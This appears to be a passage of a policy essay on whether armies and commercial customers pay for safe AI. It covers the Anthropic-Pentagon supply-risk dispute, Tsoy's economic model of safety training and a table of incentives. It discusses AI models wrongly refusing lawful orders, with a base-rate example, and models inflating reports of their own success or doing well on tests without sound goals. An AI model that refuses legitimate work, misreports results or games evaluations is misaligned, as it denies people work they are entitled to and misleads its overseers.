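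The government normally uses this label for companies that might let an enemy spy on or sabotage its systems. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, as an ordinary customer who dislikes a vendor's terms would. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the Pentagon instead used a rarely invoked law on supply chain security. Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

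Both sides had serious reasons. Amodei argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so such weapons could endanger soldiers as well as civilians. For the government, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reports. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that armed forces face operational uncertainty if an essential vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

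Thayer has a point. An officer who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work during the operation, and a company in San Francisco is poorly placed to judge a battle. The officer would also have reason to worry about an ammunition supplier that reserved the right to approve targets. But Anthropic's limits were in the contract from the start, so the Pentagon could have planned around them.

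Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had acted under two different laws. The courts have so far disagreed:

| Date (2026) | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the exclusion while the case continues |
| 27 August | District court in California | Rules that the Pentagon acted illegally |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
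| 13 October | Appeals court in Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Huamani (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Lin also noted that days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. In Washington, the appeals court majority thought that Hegseth had enough evidence of a risk and that it was his job to weigh it. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also given AI's unpredictability as his reason for limiting what the model could do.

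The exclusion remained in force after the September ruling, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

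OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks were failing. It accepted wording that allowed all lawful purposes, but said its contract still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It argued that law and Pentagon policy already contained these limits, and that it could help enforce them by keeping the models on cloud servers with its own safeguards and staff. But such a limit on weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control, and American policy doesn't always require it.

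### Whether the limits paid

The Pentagon clearly punished Anthropic, whatever its motive. It cancelled the company's contracts, and Anthropic told the court that other cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other AI companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. Those companies could see what had happened to a vendor that refused. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

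The reason for the punishment is less clear. If Lin is right that it was public criticism, another company might keep the same limits by staying quiet. OpenAI's agreement partly supports this, though its limits are weaker. The administration was also divided. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes a Pentagon official defending the exclusion in September after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

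Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and several technology industry groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Such support might help a company hire researchers or attract cautious customers, but nobody has shown that it made up for Anthropic's lost contracts.

The dispute was about a vendor's right to restrict its customer, so it gives little evidence about whether the Pentagon would pay for a model that behaves carefully on the army's own instructions. An army could dislike Anthropic's limits and still want a drone that does not attack family cars, because its own commanders would decide what the drone should spare.

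It is harder to separate the two when a model refuses orders. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and a clause that allows "any lawful use" doesn't require a model to carry out illegal ones. But the model would have to decide which orders are illegal, and it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the model refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would refuse:

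- 99 of the 100 unlawful orders
- 999 of the 99,900 lawful orders

About 91% of its refusals would be mistakes. Commanders would mostly remember the times it failed them, and would probably ask for a model that refused less. To make even half of the refusals correct, the developer would have to cut the error rate on lawful orders to about 0.1%. An army might accept a model that warned an officer or asked for confirmation instead of refusing. That would give less protection, because a commander determined to give an illegal order could confirm it.

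### Why companies pay for some safety

Businesses have bought AI for customer service, programming and office work, and they often lose money when it goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this market mathematically, with one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms. A firm might be a travel agency whose chatbot could embarrass it by giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

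Events in the model happen in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It negotiates a fee with each firm.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

*c* = *a* + *b*/*x*ᵝ

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *x* is the amount of safety training, measured in examples. The number *b* describes how much accidents cost the firm, and β how quickly more training reduces them. A firm picks the *x* that makes the combined cost of accidents and training as small as possible:

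*A*·*b*/*x*ᵝ + λ·*x*

*A* is how much the firm's profit suffers when its costs rise, and λ is the price of one training example. The best choice is where one more example saves exactly what it costs. If β is 1, this gives:

*x* = √(*A*·*b*/λ)

With *A* and λ both at 1, a firm with a *b* of 100 wants ten units of safety training. If accidents cost it only a quarter as much, it wants five. A firm that pays nothing for accidents has no reason to do any safety training, even if they are terrible for someone else.

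A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so competing firms each do more safety training than would maximise the whole industry's profits. This isn't necessarily more than is good for society, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. But more competition can reduce total safety training, since firms that earn less have less to gain from lowering their costs.

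The provider has weaker incentives. Tsoy assumes that accidents don't hurt its reputation or make it liable, so it gains from safety only through higher fees, and the firms keep part of the benefit. If the firms also train the model themselves, a provider that captures half the benefit, and whose training is only moderately relevant to what the firms do, may do as little as a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the shortfall, but each has to pay separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them.

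In this model, rules that require a minimum level of safety never reduce safety training, and higher fines for accidents increase it by raising *b*. If the rules are too strict, firms may stop using the AI or the provider may leave the market.

Tsoy's results cover everyday mistakes, such as offensive language and bad advice, and exclude catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the model less useful. That assumption seems fair for a travel agent's chatbot but doubtful for an army, which might find that a more careful adviser also concedes more in a crisis.

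### Harm that never reaches the buyer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, highlights harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Markets handle all three badly. If a million people each lose a little, few will complain. If the damage appears years later, the managers who chose the product may have left. And if nobody can tell which system caused the harm, customers can't avoid that system.

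In Tsoy's equation, such harms reduce *b*. Suppose *b* is 100 when the firm pays for all the damage that accidents cause. If the firm pays for only a tenth of the damage, *b* is 10 and the firm does about 3.2 units of safety training instead of 10, so accidents happen about three times as often. If it pays for a hundredth, it does one unit and accidents happen ten times as often.

An army that buys AI is in the same position as one of Tsoy's firms. Its *b* is high for a drone that mistakes decoys for targets, but may be close to zero for a mistaken strike on a distant road. Bad advice in a crisis can also do damage that is delayed and spread across whole countries.

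Armies benefit from improvements that other customers pay for. The Pentagon's technology chief said that the number of staff using commercial AI tools through GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Much of the reported use is office work, such as drafting personnel evaluations and award citations. If a bank pays to make a model more accurate, the model will probably also be more accurate when an army uses it for office work.

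This benefit shrinks as the work becomes less like anything a company does. Tsoy represents how well the provider's training carries over to the customer's task with a number ρ between 0 and 1. Training on *n* of the provider's examples is worth as much to the customer as training on *n* to the power ρ of its own. So 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the customer's when ρ is 0.5, but only ten when ρ is 0.25.

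No commercial customer needs a model trained to judge whether a warning shot is the start of an invasion, so ρ is probably low for the crises that matter most. The army would have to pay for that training itself, and wargames suggest it might not always want the more restrained model. The outlook is better for a model's goals in new situations, because companies also give AI unfamiliar tasks and dislike unpleasant surprises. They would pay for sound goals if they could recognise them. But current tests can't establish a model's goals with confidence, so vendors can get much of the reward just by building models that do well on the tests.

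Truthful reporting has a similar problem. The Pentagon has made "objectively truthful" answers a purchasing criterion, but Hegseth introduced it to exclude models with ideological tuning. A model could pass a benchmark for ideological tuning and still overstate how many enemy trucks it had destroyed. Officers who like good news may even prefer the inflated count. Companies face the same temptation, but missing revenue usually exposes a false sales figure.

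Therefore, no buyer reliably pays for military AI that shows restraint in crises, pursues sound goals in new situations or refuses unlawful orders. Demand for AI that spares civilians is only slightly more reliable, because the armies with the strongest reason to pay for it are those fighting among people whose help they need.

The table rates the direct reward for each property and leaves out spillover from other work. The ratings are judgments, and a question mark means the evidence is thin or conflicting.

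| Property | Reward from armies | Reward from commercial customers |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | High. Commanders reject tools they can't direct. | High. Customers notice at once and can switch to another product. |
| Resisting manipulation | High. The enemy exploits any weakness it finds. | High. Fraudsters and hackers cost the customer money. |
| Sparing own forces | High. The army loses its own people, though the Patriot shows that repairs can be slow. | Low. Companies have no troops, and work on protecting staff from machines carries over only in part. |
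| Truthful reporting | Medium (?). Bad information loses battles, but officers may reward reports of success. | Medium. Errors cost money when someone checks, and often nobody does. |
| Sparing civilians | Low to medium (?). It depends on whether the army needs local help and whether outsiders can punish it. | Medium (?). Companies can be liable for injuring bystanders, but few of their products resemble weapons. |
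| Restraint in crises | Uncertain, and possibly negative (?). Armies fear an unwanted war but also fear backing down. | Low. Almost no company needs advice on when to use force. |
| Sound goals in new situations | Low until something goes wrong (?). A wrong goal can look like success. | Medium (?). Customers want it but can't tell whether they are getting it. |
| Refusing unlawful orders | Low, and possibly negative (?). The law forbids such orders, but most refusals may be mistakes. | Medium (?). Companies don't want to be liable for helping with crimes, but needless refusals annoy their customers. |
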